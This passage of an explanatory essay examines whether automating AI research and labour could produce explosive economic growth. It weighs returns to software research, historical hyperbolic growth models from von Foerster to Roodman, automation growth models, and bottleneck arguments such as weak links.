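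The ratio matters for what happens next. Imagine that AI then takes over all the research, that the number of chips stays fixed, and that software efficiency at first doubles every four months. The table shows how efficient the software becomes if λ is 0.6 and computing power for experiments is no obstacle:

| Year | λ/β = 0.8 | λ/β = 1 | λ/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
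| 2 | 25 | 64 | about 220 |
| 3 | 82 | 512 | about 18,000 |
| 4 | about 220 | 4,096 | about 55 million |

After four years the columns differ enormously, but after one year they differ by less than a factor of two. In the first column, the pace falls by about a quarter in the first year. That is about METR's margin of error, so a laboratory could be following any of the three columns without yet knowing which. The right-hand column would also eventually stop matching reality, because each round of improvement takes time and software efficiency presumably has a ceiling.

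The ratio alone does not determine the speed either. If λ were 0.3 and β 0.25, the ratio would still be 1.2, but each doubling of efficiency would raise the pace by only about 3.5% instead of 7%.

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound is the main open question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no clear bottlenecks and no strong diminishing returns. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that this judgment covers the next year. METR's judgment is good evidence that the pace will not suddenly collapse, but we would expect to see much the same evidence at this stage in the case described in the table's first column.

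Results from real laboratories are also harder to interpret than the table, because the laboratories' inputs keep growing. The median OpenAI researcher's use of AI roughly quadrupled in value between the September and November reports, and the company's computing power has grown significantly since 2025. A laboratory that buys more AI labour every month will speed up for a while even if λ/β is well below 1. The clearest sign of compounding would be research that kept speeding up while spending on AI, chips and people stayed level. No company has reported such a test, and companies have little reason to freeze their budgets to run one.

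Better measurements may be hard to get. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic's models score close to the maximum on many of the company's benchmarks, so further improvement is hard to see. Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps can be unreliable. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster.

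The tools have improved greatly since then, but METR could not simply repeat the trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* explains that more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who remained probably gained the least from it, so the new data likely underestimate the speed-up.

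## Whether the long history of growth points to an explosion

Another argument for explosive growth draws on thousands of years of history, while measurements of AI research cover only a few. World population took more than a thousand years to double in early farming times, several centuries in the Middle Ages and about forty years in the late twentieth century. Someone who extends that trend should expect growth to keep speeding up.

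### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

The most famous extension of the trend came from three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and fitted them with a single formula:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. At t = 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026, the bracket reaches zero and N becomes infinite. The formula's typical error was about 7%. On this curve, population doubles each time about half the remaining time passes. According to the paper, Napoleon could have used the formula to predict the date of doomsday to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300.

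The formula was based on a contrast between people and fruit flies in a milk bottle. Crowded flies compete for food, so their population grows more slowly. People can communicate, and a larger population might cooperate so well that it acts like one player in a game against nature. Each person then adds more to growth as the population rises, and the growth exponent comes out at about 2, well above the threshold for singular growth.

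| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 |

When the predicted date passed, world population was growing at a little under 0.9% a year. The paper gave a margin of 5.5 years either way, but its curve was already badly wrong by 2010.

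The formula's failure took a long time to show. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway from the paper's publication to doomsday. But the growth rate had already peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s. According to United Nations figures, women had about five children on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half by the late 2010s.

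Von Foerster and his colleagues expected technology to keep feeding everyone, so that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They wanted a mechanism to hold families to just over two children, and mentioned legislation and heavy taxes. In most countries, parents reduced their families to about that size without either. People had stopped having more children as their incomes rose, which the formula did not account for.

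### More people, more ideas, more people

The economist Michael Kremer later supplied the theory that the engineers lacked. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) combined two old ideas. Thomas Malthus had argued that population grows to the largest size that the available technology can feed. Simon Kuznets had argued that a larger population contains more inventors, whose discoveries everyone can use.

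Suppose first that each person has the same chance of inventing something. The percentage growth rate of technology, A, is then proportional to population, P:

(dA/dt)/A = gP

where g is each person's research productivity. Now suppose that better technology lets a fixed amount of land support more people at the same income. If α is the percentage by which output rises when the number of workers rises by 1%, population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. With α at two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Putting the two together gives

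(dP/dt)/P = gP/(1 − α)

A population that is twice as large therefore grows at twice the percentage rate, which is almost exactly von Foerster's formula.

Kremer tested this on 37 population estimates from a million years ago to the late twentieth century. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual growth, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the slope roughly doubled to 1.11 when Kremer used only 11 evenly spaced dates. Even the smaller slope implies that today's population of 8.3 billion should be growing by more than 4% a year, about five times the actual rate.

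World totals can't separate the effect of population from everything else that changed over the same millennia, so Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another. Societies with more land, and so more people at the start, had faster technological change. This is better evidence that population size matters, although there were few such societies and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

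Kremer's fuller model explains the break in the trend. Population can't respond instantly to better technology because there is a limit to how fast people will have children. Once technology improves faster than population can keep up, income per person rises. At low incomes, this leads to more surviving children, but at high incomes it leads to fewer, since parents' time becomes more valuable and education matters more. This fall in birth rates is part of the demographic transition. In the model, the feedback loop between technology and population breaks because it has been running so fast. Kremer was explaining a decline that had already begun, not predicting one, but his explanation doesn't require famine or environmental collapse.

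### Foraging, farming and industry

Hanson read the same history as a few long stretches of exponential growth with jumps between them. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used estimates of world output, mostly by the economist Brad De Long, going back two million years. A revised version of the paper gives these three modes:

| Mode | Doubling time of world output | When it became the largest |
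|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The model's average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best singular curve, which reached infinity in 2004. But the model has eight adjustable numbers, far more than a singular curve needs, so it should fit more closely.

Each growth mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the next jump is of similar size, the world economy will start doubling every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson called that "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but it comes from only three earlier jumps, one of them from the growth of animal brains to the spread of human foragers. The abstract of a later version says only that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

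The model's timing has been poor so far. Foraging lasted for about nine doublings of output and farming for fewer than eight. If industry had lasted for as many, its successor would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Industry also hasn't reached the growth rate the model assigns to it. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12% a year, but world output took 19 years to double after 2000. A simpler version of the model, which adds four exponentials together, puts the industrial doubling time at a more realistic 15 years.

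Hanson's account suggests where to look for another jump, because a new mode of growth should exist on a small scale long before it affects the total. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. An observer at the time could have noticed this small activity growing at the pace the whole economy would later reach. But many other things grow quickly for a while and never come to dominate the economy.

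### Roodman's forecast of 2047

David Roodman, an economist then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether plagues, wars and lucky inventions could account for the bumps in a single accelerating trend. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used a model that is roughly

growth rate = sY^B + δ + random shocks

where Y is world output, s is a rate of investment and δ is mostly depreciation. B is the growth exponent minus 1, so any value above zero allows singular growth. The shocks feed into later growth, so that a bad century can delay everything after it.

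Fitted to output since 10,000 BC, the model gives B = 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Its median date for infinite output is 2047. Other choices of data on output move the date to between 2041 and 2060, while data on population alone put it at 2175. The model gives odds of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that no explosion ever comes, but those odds cover only chance variation within the model, not the much larger chance that the model is wrong. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, and suggests reading the result as a sign that output may increase greatly or that the system may collapse.

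Roodman's forecast date for the explosion moved later as newer data was added. With data up to 2000, the median forecast was 2031, or 31 years ahead. With data up to 2019, it was 2047, still 28 years ahead. Output was above the model's predictions throughout the nineteenth century and has fallen increasingly below them since 1960.

Roodman's best argument for taking the trend seriously comes from growth theory. Standard models produce steady growth by assuming that some input, such as population or technology, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. If every input instead depends on output, growth almost always accelerates or collapses, so steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. American income per person has risen by about 1.7% a year since 1820, even though population growth, the most natural candidate for a steady outside cause, fell from 2.9% to 0.7%. But economists'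 difficulty in explaining two centuries of steady growth is a weak reason to expect it to end.

### Population figures from before anyone counted

All these fits depend on estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago. The researcher Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an older book. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020), he concluded that very little empirical evidence supports a smooth acceleration before modern times.

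Agreement between the data sets is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share a source. The economic historian Angus Maddison relied heavily on a 1978 population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for every date before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Kremer and Roodman used the same atlas. The income figures are even less reliable. Roodman assumed $400 a person for 10,000 BC and earlier, and filled most gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income dropping slightly across the Black Death, although historians think that the survivors in Europe became richer.

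Whether population growth appears to have accelerated before 1500 can depend on a single estimate. In Kremer's table, the world had 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. Population doubled about every 1,850 years in the first period and every 1,130 years in the second, so growth accelerated. If the true figure for AD 1 was 255 million, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,030 years, and growth slowed. An error of that size is well within the 75% margin that Roodman took from a historical database.

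Kremer had a partial defence, because random errors tend to hide his pattern. An estimate that is too low makes a small population seem to grow quickly afterwards. Roodman's date depends largely on the modern data. When he cut the oldest estimates by nearly two-thirds, and later ones by less, the median moved only from 2047 to 2050. The ancient data matter for judging whether the industrial revolution continued an old trend or started a new one.

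### A single change that looks like a trend

Garfinkel thought a one-off change fit the evidence at least as well. When he fitted a curve like Roodman's to population up to 1700, the exponent B could have been from about −0.2 to 0.5, a range that includes plain exponential growth. He pointed to differences between the farming and industrial economies that could explain a single large rise in growth, including fossil fuels, mass education and organised research.

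A series of one-off changes can look like a smooth acceleration. Imagine ten regions of equal size that all grow by 0.1% a year. In 1700 one of them industrialises and jumps to 2%, and another follows every 30 years. Each region speeds up only once, but the world's growth rate rises for 270 years, because more regions make the jump and the early ones become a larger part of the total. It then stays at 2%. Someone with data only up to 1900 would see the growth rate rising with the size of the economy, and might predict an explosion.

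Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Garfinkel that growth accelerated over the centuries since 1500, the only period with reasonably good data. He added that explaining growth by separate jumps takes more assumptions than a continuous trend with noise. Garfinkel answered that a single transition could last several centuries. Some of the early acceleration may also have been a fluke, since potatoes and maize from the Americas allowed populations elsewhere to grow. In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Roodman said that growth might well accelerate in episodes, and he put significant weight on the possibility that they are all in the past. But he said episodes don't rule out a singularity. If Hanson's next growth mode doubled output every week or so, the one after it could arrive within days.

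The years since 1960 are the clearest evidence against a continuing trend. In a separate report on explosive growth, Open Philanthropy found that income per person in the richest countries has risen about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Growth may even be slower than exponential. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon 2026) found that productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, rises by about the same absolute amount each year, which is linear growth. *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2023) found that this yearly gain had increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. That pattern is closer to a few separate jumps than to a smooth acceleration, but it leaves room for another jump.

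### Charts of milestones

Some versions of the argument count important events instead of people or output. The French writer François Meyer may have made the first such argument, in 1947. Roodman reports that Meyer picked four dates at which human development turned upward: 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and 1750. The gaps are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, so each is roughly 40% as long as the one before. If that continued, infinitely many turning points would occur by about 2180. But adding the invention of writing, in about 3300 BC, breaks the pattern, because the second gap is then more than twice as long as the first.

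Kurzweil published the best-known chart of this kind in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). It runs from the origin of life to the personal computer and plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened. The points fall close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. To answer the charge that he had picked convenient events, Kurzweil also combined fifteen lists of events, most of them compiled by other people.

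That protects the chart from one person's taste, but the compilers may all remember the recent past in more detail. Suppose a list has equal numbers of events from 10 to 100 years ago, 100 to 1,000 years ago, and 1,000 to 10,000 years ago. The gaps between events will shrink towards the present whatever happened in history. A scholar who drew up such a list in 1500 would have found a singularity due in about 1500. Population and output at least have definitions that don't depend on what a compiler finds important, so milestone charts add very little to the case.

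### Minds that don't have to be born

The trend broke when more output stopped leading to more people, and so to more inventors. AI could take the place of population growth, because a richer economy can build more computers and run more artificial researchers on them. A reader commenting on *1960 The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, a blog post by Scott Alexander, observed that AI systems can copy themselves, so the human birth rate need no longer hold growth back.

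This is a good answer to the demographic objection, but restoring the link would not by itself bring back the old acceleration. Ideas have become harder to find, and in recent decades the number of researchers has grown much faster than the population without speeding up growth in the richest countries. Roodman adapted economists' estimates for the United States between 1930 and 2015. The adapted estimates imply that each doubling of technology cuts the percentage gain from a given research budget to about a sixteenth.

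In Roodman's illustrative model, even this isn't enough to make a steady state possible. The gain would have to fall to about a thousandth, because a richer economy has not only a bigger research budget but also more equipment and workers, which raise output again. The result depends on output being able to produce workers. That was true of people in Kremer's farming world but has not been true since the demographic transition. Whether it becomes true of machines depends on what they can do, and population records don't measure that.

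### How much weight the record bears

In *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky judged the past a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That seems right for the trend as a whole, but too generous for any particular date predicted from it. One forecast had population becoming infinite last month, Hanson's next growth mode is decades late by one of his own measures, and the projected date of Roodman's explosion has moved later almost as fast as time has passed. The record is much stronger evidence against the opposite assumption, that 2–4% a year is a natural limit on growth, because for most of history such growth would have looked as extraordinary as 30% does now.

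The estimated chance of another acceleration depends heavily on whether one counts by centuries or by doublings of world output. Growth has accelerated twice in roughly the last 12,000 years, with farming and then with industry, which suggests a chance of less than 2% in any given century. But by Hanson's figures, output has doubled about 26 times since the foragers began, or 13 doublings for each acceleration. At the present pace of about five doublings a century, that suggests a chance of about a third per century. Counting by doublings makes more sense if a larger economy produces more new ideas, as Kremer argued. With only two events to count, neither estimate is very reliable, and evidence about AI itself could reasonably outweigh both.

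## How machines that replace workers could multiply economic growth

In ordinary growth models, investment alone cannot keep an economy growing, mainly because a richer economy can buy more machines but not more people. If machines could do everything workers do, this limit would disappear, and growth might speed up greatly even if no machine were smarter than the person it replaced.

### Ovens without bakers

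Suppose a bakery has two bakers and two ovens. A third oven lets them bake a little more bread, but a tenth adds almost nothing, because nobody has time to fill it. Economists often describe a whole economy in a similar way, with the production function

Y = AK^α L^(1−α)

Here Y is yearly output, K is capital (machines, buildings and equipment), L is labour and A is the level of technology. With α at 0.3, a typical value, doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only 23%.

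People invest a fraction s of output, and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year, so capital grows at a rate of sY/K − δ. Suppose s is 0.3, δ is 0.1, and a year's output is worth half the capital stock. Capital then grows by 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 5% a year. But output grows more slowly than capital, so Y/K falls. When it reaches one-third, all investment goes into replacing what wears out, and growth stops. By then, capital has less than doubled and output is only about 19% higher. After that, only more workers or better technology can raise output.

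### When output can buy workers

Now suppose that machines fill the ovens too, and do every other job in the economy. Workers become one more kind of capital, and twice as much capital produces twice as much:

Y = AK

A is now the yearly output of each unit of capital. Each year the economy adds sAK of new capital and loses δK, so the growth rate of capital, and of output with it, is

growth = sA − δ

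With the same saving and depreciation as before, output grows 5% a year if A is 0.5, doubling about every 14 years. If A is 2, it grows 50% a year and doubles in well under two years. In both cases, the growth rate stays constant as capital accumulates, even without new ideas.

The formula doesn't guarantee fast growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the American capital stock at $70 trillion, roughly two and a half times the country's yearly output. That makes A about 0.4 and growth about 2%. For growth to be faster, automation has to raise output per unit of capital, which it can do if machine workers are cheap. For example, a bakery that can buy extra bakers cheaply will run its ovens all night and make more bread with each oven.

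Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how cheap is cheap enough. They took an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and priced chips with the same power at about $15,000. If software could match the brain's efficiency, growth would pass 30% a year with a saving rate of about 20%, ignoring depreciation. This is what their formula gives for several prices, with saving at 0.3 and depreciation at 0.1:

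| Cost of a machine worker | Yearly output per unit of capital | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 0.3 | −1% a year |
| $50,000 | 0.65 | 9% a year |
| $15,000 | 1.5 | 35% a year |
| $5,000 | 3.2 | 87% a year |

The price is very uncertain. Some estimates of the brain's computing power are ten times higher, and using them would lower the economy's growth from 35% to zero. But the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, so a little over eight years of progress would make up for this. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies, which many jobs need.

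One objection is that more workers do not make people richer in the way the formula suggests. If the human population doubled, output might double because there would be twice as many customers. Machine workers buy nothing for themselves, so the same people would have to find uses for everything the machines make, and people don't want ten times as much bread. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that output would be orders of magnitude higher if everyone in a country lived as its wealthiest residents do, even without new inventions. They still think explosive growth would be much harder to reach if AI couldn't also speed up research.

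### Hanson's rising water

Hanson made the case for general readers in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum. He called human time and attention the one permanent shortage in the economy. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so no improvement to a single industry could matter nearly as much as a substitute for labour. He expected the substitute to be a computer copy of a human brain. The first might cost billions of dollars to develop, but the millionth copy might cost only thousands.

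Machines have been replacing workers for centuries without causing an explosion in growth. To explain why the next stage might be different, Hanson pictured all tasks as a landscape and machines as a rising sea. So far the sea has climbed a slope, covering a few jobs at a time and often raising the value of the jobs still above water. Cheap car assembly, for example, raised the wages of car designers. But if one kind of machine had roughly the abilities of a human, a vast number of jobs would lie on a plateau at nearly the same height, and a small further improvement would let machines do almost all of them.

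Hanson thought growth would speed up for three reasons once machines could replace workers. A factory can make a machine worker much faster than parents and schools can produce a human one, which by itself might double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows, so the cost of machine workers would fall at that pace. And as more people and firms used computers, computers would improve faster.

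Hanson wrote that the world economy might double in "somewhere from a week to a month", but he based this on the size of past jumps in growth, not on those three reasons. Applied to his 15-year doubling time, jumps of 60 to 250 times give about three weeks to three months. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a model that Hanson built in 2001, in which machine workers raise growth from 4.3% a year to about 40%, the pace at which computing capacity was improving. The economic mechanism therefore supports growth roughly ten times as fast as before, with the economy doubling about every two years rather than in weeks.

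### Adding machines that do research

With technology fixed, full automation gives a high but steady growth rate. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show what happens when technology improves as well. If A rises at a rate g, then

growth = g + sA − δ

Suppose A starts at 0.5 and improves by 2% a year. Output grows by 7% a year at first, by 22% after 35 years, when A has doubled, and by 52% after 70 years. This growth is super-exponential, but output is finite at every date.

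In that example, technology improves at the same pace however rich the economy gets. If machines do the research too, a richer economy buys more research, and growth can become singular. Whether it does depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. For the American economy as a whole, Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of about 0.32 for the returns ratio λ/β. At that value, a feedback loop in software alone would fade, but in the whole economy, extra output also pays for more machines.

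Suppose an economy doubles both its machines and its research effort. If twice as many machines make twice as much, output doubles even without new technology. The added research eventually raises technology by 25%, because 2^0.32 is about 1.25, so output ends up 2.5 times as high. Growth accelerates because doubling the inputs more than doubles output. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth still accelerates unless doubling the machines raises output by less than about 60%, which might happen if land or minerals ran short.

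Aghion and colleagues found that growth can be singular even if people still do some of the work. Let machines do a share a of the tasks in production and a share b of those in research. A 1% improvement in technology then eventually supports σ/(1 − a) per cent more capital, where σ measures how strongly technology raises output. Capital that is 1% larger eventually improves technology by b/(1 − φ) per cent, where φ measures how far existing ideas help people find new ones. The effect of one trip round the loop is the product of the two:

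γ = σ/(1 − a) × b/(1 − φ)

Growth is singular if γ is above 1. If a, b and φ are all one-half and σ is 1, γ is 2, so automating half the tasks would be more than enough. But a φ of one-half is optimistic. If we replace 1/(1 − φ) with 0.32 to match the estimate for the American economy, machines would have to do about 76% of the tasks in both production and research.

This result assumes that plentiful output from some tasks can make up for scarce output from others. Aghion and colleagues consider the opposite assumption more natural, and under it only complete automation produces an explosion. They also think that even full automation might not be enough, because if good ideas run out, better researchers will have little left to find. Automation could even slow innovation if one step in each invention still needed people, because machines would make new products obsolete so quickly that nobody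 could profit from paying for the human step.

Another difficulty is that research may be hard to divide. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that in the usual models, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. In his example, a robot factory with unlimited engineers would still not double its productivity in ten minutes, because the engineers have to find, install and test improvements, one round after another. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more engineers work at once, but somebody has to develop those tools too.

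In Trammell's model, the usual result still holds if these tools improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows. If they improve more slowly, but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens but takes longer to arrive. If they only keep pace with ordinary exponential growth, automated research may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has yet measured which of these cases is closest to the truth.

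A second identical factory produces as much as the first, but making the same discovery twice adds almost nothing. The case for fast growth from machine labour is therefore stronger than the case for growth that keeps accelerating through machine research.

### Epoch AI's simulated economy

Epoch AI built many of these ideas into a model that anyone can run online, called GATE. It works as a loop:

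1. Investment buys computer chips, and research that improves chips and AI software.
2. More computing power lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy.
3. AI workers, people and capital together produce output.
4. Part of that output pays for the next round of investment.

The technical paper *GATE* (2025) models an economy in which an imaginary planner decides how much to invest to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how much computing power each task requires. Technology outside AI never improves, so all the extra growth comes from accumulating machine workers and other capital. Holding that technology fixed probably makes the results too low. *GATE* leaves out such improvements partly because including them often produces singular growth, and its method can't handle unlimited consumption.

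Other assumptions make the results too high. Epoch AI acknowledges in its announcement of the *GATE* model (2025) that software alone replaces every worker in the simulation, including those whose jobs would require a robot. During automation, the simulated economy grows by 6% to 60% a year, which is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3%.

Three months later, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in the model sped up more easily than they had expected. With the default settings, growth could pass 20% a year once AI could do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it could do between 50% and 70%. They then made the model more cautious by assuming that AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, that investors are unsure how much AI will ever automate, and that workers who lose their jobs cannot move to other tasks. Growth still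 reached 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated.

The model's investment figures are a reason to distrust its timing. Its planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 24% of world output, or about 15% if investors were cautious and developers captured only part of the benefit. Actual spending on AI data centres, hardware and networks came to 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Potlogea and Ho took the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accepted that the model might be wrong in ways investors could see. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since real investors have no guarantee that enough chips will eventually replace every worker. Potlogea and Ho called the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and defended the more modest conclusion that nobody should be nearly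 certain either way.

### Robots that build robots

Computer chips can't do physical work, so replacing workers everywhere would also take robots, along with the factories, metals and power stations needed to make and run them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, uses the return that robots would earn to estimate how quickly their number could grow. A humanoid robot that cost $100,000 and earned 200% a year would pay for itself in six months. If owners spent the earnings on more robots, the number could double within months, and outside investment could make it grow faster still.

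The time a robot takes to pay for itself depends on human wages, so it is a poor guide to how fast industry can copy itself. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock, doing work that people are paid $30 an hour to do, earns back its price in six weeks. But wages would fall as robots became common, and the owner's profit would not shorten the time it takes to build a steelworks.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates growth from what each industry needs from the others, not from wages. US government tables record how much steel, electricity, machinery and other inputs each of 402 industries buys. Binder took the tables for 2017, replaced workers with robots and chips, and applied John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow when it makes all its own inputs. He found that a fully automated economy could double its physical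 output about once a year without any new technology. Construction delays would lengthen this to less than two years. If the economy reinvested only half its output and people consumed the rest, it would double every 20 months.

Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and most of the remainder replaces worn-out capital. Building more factories would make little sense without workers to staff them. Binder's automated economy would also make different things, mainly machinery, materials, energy and more factories, and would need few of the houses, shops and offices that make up much of today's capital. Robots and chips are a small part of everything it would have to build, so even a tenfold rise in their cost would barely slow its growth. This helps explain why the price of a machine worker hardly matters in Binder's calculation but dominates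 Erdil and Besiroglu's.

Physical output could double every year without explosive growth in measured GDP. If machines made steel and cars almost free, producing a thousand times more of both might add little to GDP. Binder therefore does not convert his result into GDP. He argues that the number of things an economy can build, including weapons, matters more than their price.

Growth at this pace could not start immediately, because almost none of the machinery exists yet. In Binder's simulations, total economic output takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years, far more than manufacturers could make now. Epoch AI found that robot production has doubled about every three years on average. The supply of high-precision reducers,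 the gearboxes in a robot's joints, limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times current output, but reaching 32 million a year would take six more doublings.

Later doublings could be faster if technology improved. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, describe three phases: AI directs human workers, then machines reproduce without human help, and finally machines build products atom by atom. They discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses examples from biology to look for an upper limit. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, can double its mass in under two days, and one bacterium divides in less than ten minutes. These examples show that very fast replication is possible, but they are weak evidence of how fast an industrial economy could grow, because it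 has to reproduce chip factories and mines as well, while duckweed only has to make more duckweed.

### The condition that does the most work

All these results have the form "if machines can do the work, then growth will be fast", and some of the conditions matter much more than others. With output at twice the capital stock, halving the saving rate from 0.3 to 0.15 cuts growth from 50% a year to 20%, which is still faster than the world economy has ever grown. Saving might also rise. *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* summarises a 1998 paper in which Hanson argued that human impatience normally limits investment, but that in his fast mode of growth the only limit is how much wealth the world has to invest.

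The condition that machines can replace workers in every essential task does far more of the work. Aghion and colleagues start from an older model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which output per person grows at a rate of

g/(1 − α)

where α is now the share of tasks that machines do. If technology improves by 1% a year, growth is 1.5% with a third of tasks automated, 10% with nine-tenths automated and 20% with 95% automated. The last few tasks make more difference than all the earlier ones. But the model also implies that growth should have climbed throughout two centuries of automation, and in the United States it stayed fairly steady for most of the twentieth. Perhaps people invent new kinds of work as fast as machines take over the old ones. Or perhaps the tasks that remain hold back the rest far more than Zeira's model allows, which is the most serious objection to the whole argument.

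Estimates of how likely explosive growth is depend heavily on this condition. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even by 2100. In an earlier report, Davidson gave explosive growth only a 30% chance this century, even assuming that sufficiently advanced AI arrives. These figures are judgments, not model outputs. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against much confidence in theirs because it applies growth theory to conditions in which nobody has tested it.

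The number of machine workers may soon matter less than what each of them can do. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million of the most advanced AI agents at once, compared with an American labour force of about 165 million people. Binder argues that machines will take over physical jobs soon after mental ones. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and later to perform surgery, so he says the hardware could already do skilled work and lacked only a cheap mind to control it. But he also writes that current AI is not close to doing everything a person can, and that he has tried and failed to automate his own job.

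## Why slow tasks may hold back the whole economy

An ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet American income per person still grows at about 2% a year, as it has for 150 years. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) attributes this to weak links, tasks that limit total output however cheap or plentiful the other tasks become. A computer can invert a matrix (a large table of numbers) almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which one to invert. If AI made most tasks nearly free and left a few to people, those few could hold back the whole economy.

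Economists also call this the O-ring theory. Kremer proposed it in 1993, the same year as his population model, and named it after the rubber seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. That failure would have destroyed the shuttle even if every other part had been perfect.

### How much a free task adds

The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily people switch to something when it becomes cheaper. Suppose brain scans become 10% cheaper relative to nursing. If σ is 0.5, hospitals buy about 5% more scans for each hour of nursing, so scans take up a smaller share of the budget than before. If σ is 2, they buy about 20% more, and the share spent on scans rises.

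For two groups of tasks with outputs Y₁ and Y₂, economists often write total output Y as

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ)

where a₁ and a₂ are fixed weights. In a competitive market, each term's part of the sum equals that group's share of spending. Now suppose that the first group has a share s, and that machines make it free and unlimited. If σ is below 1, the exponents are negative, so the first term shrinks to zero as Y₁ goes to infinity. That leaves the second term, which was 1 − s of the old sum, and total output rises by a factor of

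(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5, this equals 1/(1 − s), and speeding up part of the economy is like speeding up part of a journey. If a commuter spends half an hour on a train and half an hour walking, an infinitely fast train only halves the journey time.

| Share of spending that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.5% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| 50% | +19% | +35% | 2 times | 8 times |
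| 90% | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 3.2 times | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

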